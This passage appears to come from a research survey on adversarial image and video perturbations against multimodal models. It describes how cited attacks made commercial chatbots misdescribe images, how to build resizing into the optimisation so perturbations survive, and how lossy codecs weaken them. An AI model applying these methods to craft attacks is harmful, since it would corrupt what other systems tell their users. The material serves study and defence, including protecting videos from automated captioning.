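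Targeted attacks on images, such as O-Attack, still work on newer commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* tested its perturbed images on the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings, and a picture of a dog as a cutting tool. These are selected examples, but in them the attack worked despite whatever processing the websites applied to uploads.

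An attacker could apply an adversarial perturbation from an image model to every frame of a video. Whether it would work depends on how the service samples and resizes the frames and whether the video was compressed first.

### Resizing and compression

Before an attacker's video reaches a model, a website usually re-encodes the file and the model's software resizes the frames. Each step can remove part of the perturbation.

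Shrinking a frame weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. If the software halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, a pattern that adds 16 to all four pixels keeps its full strength, while one that adds 16 to two pixels and subtracts 16 from the other two disappears. If the four signs are random, the average has a typical size of 8, half the original.

An attacker who expects this can include the resizing in the optimisation. With D for shrinking the frames and U for enlarging them again, the attack works on the loss

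$$L\big(U(D(V+\delta))\big)$$

instead of L(V + δ). The gradient then passes through both steps, so PGD gains nothing from changes that resizing would erase and favours coarser patterns.

In *Protecting Your Video Content*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether perturbations still work on Video-LLaMA after the video is resized. They use perturbations as a defence, to stop companies from automatically captioning people's videos and training other models on the captions. They report that the perturbations remained effective when they built resizing from 224 by 224 to 112 by 112 pixels into the attack. But they computed the perturbations on Video-LLaMA itself and knew the exact sizes in advance. The attack is harder for someone who knows neither the victim model nor its resolution.

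They also converted perturbed videos from the avi file format to mkv, and the attack still worked. This was to be expected, because they used FFV1, a lossless codec that preserves the pixel values. Video websites normally use lossy codecs.

A lossy codec typically predicts a frame from its neighbours and stores only the rounded difference. Rounding can remove a weak perturbation or strengthen it. If the codec rounds to multiples of 20, a component of size 6 becomes 0 and one of size 14 becomes 20. Codecs usually round fine detail to larger multiples, so coarse patterns tend to survive better. A pattern that stays the same in every frame might also survive better than one that changes, because the codec can copy it from the previous frame. X-Transfer might therefore lose less of its effect than an attack with a new pattern for every frame, but this needs testing.

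Tests at different budgets indicate how much losing half the perturbation matters. Liu and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between Video-LLaMA's captions and the correct ones. It was 0.79 on clean videos, 0.61 at a budget of 8 and 0.58 at 16, so the smaller budget caused 89 percent of the drop seen at the larger one. For I2V-MLLM, whose perturbations have to transfer, halving the budget from 16 to 8 left only about 60 percent of the effect above the noise floor. Compression could therefore weaken a transferred perturbation considerably even where a white-box one survives. This is only a rough guide, because an attack designed for a budget of 8 uses that budget more effectively than a stronger perturbation that a codec has damaged.

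A brief search of preprints found no measurement of how lossy video compression affects any of these transfer attacks. The JPEG test of VCP-Attack covers only still images. CAVALRY-V's results on Gemini and GPT-4.1-Mini reflect any processing inside those services, but not the compression a video website would apply first. Researchers could measure the effect of compression directly by encoding the perturbed MMBench-Video clips with a common codec at several quality settings and repeating the test on the open models.
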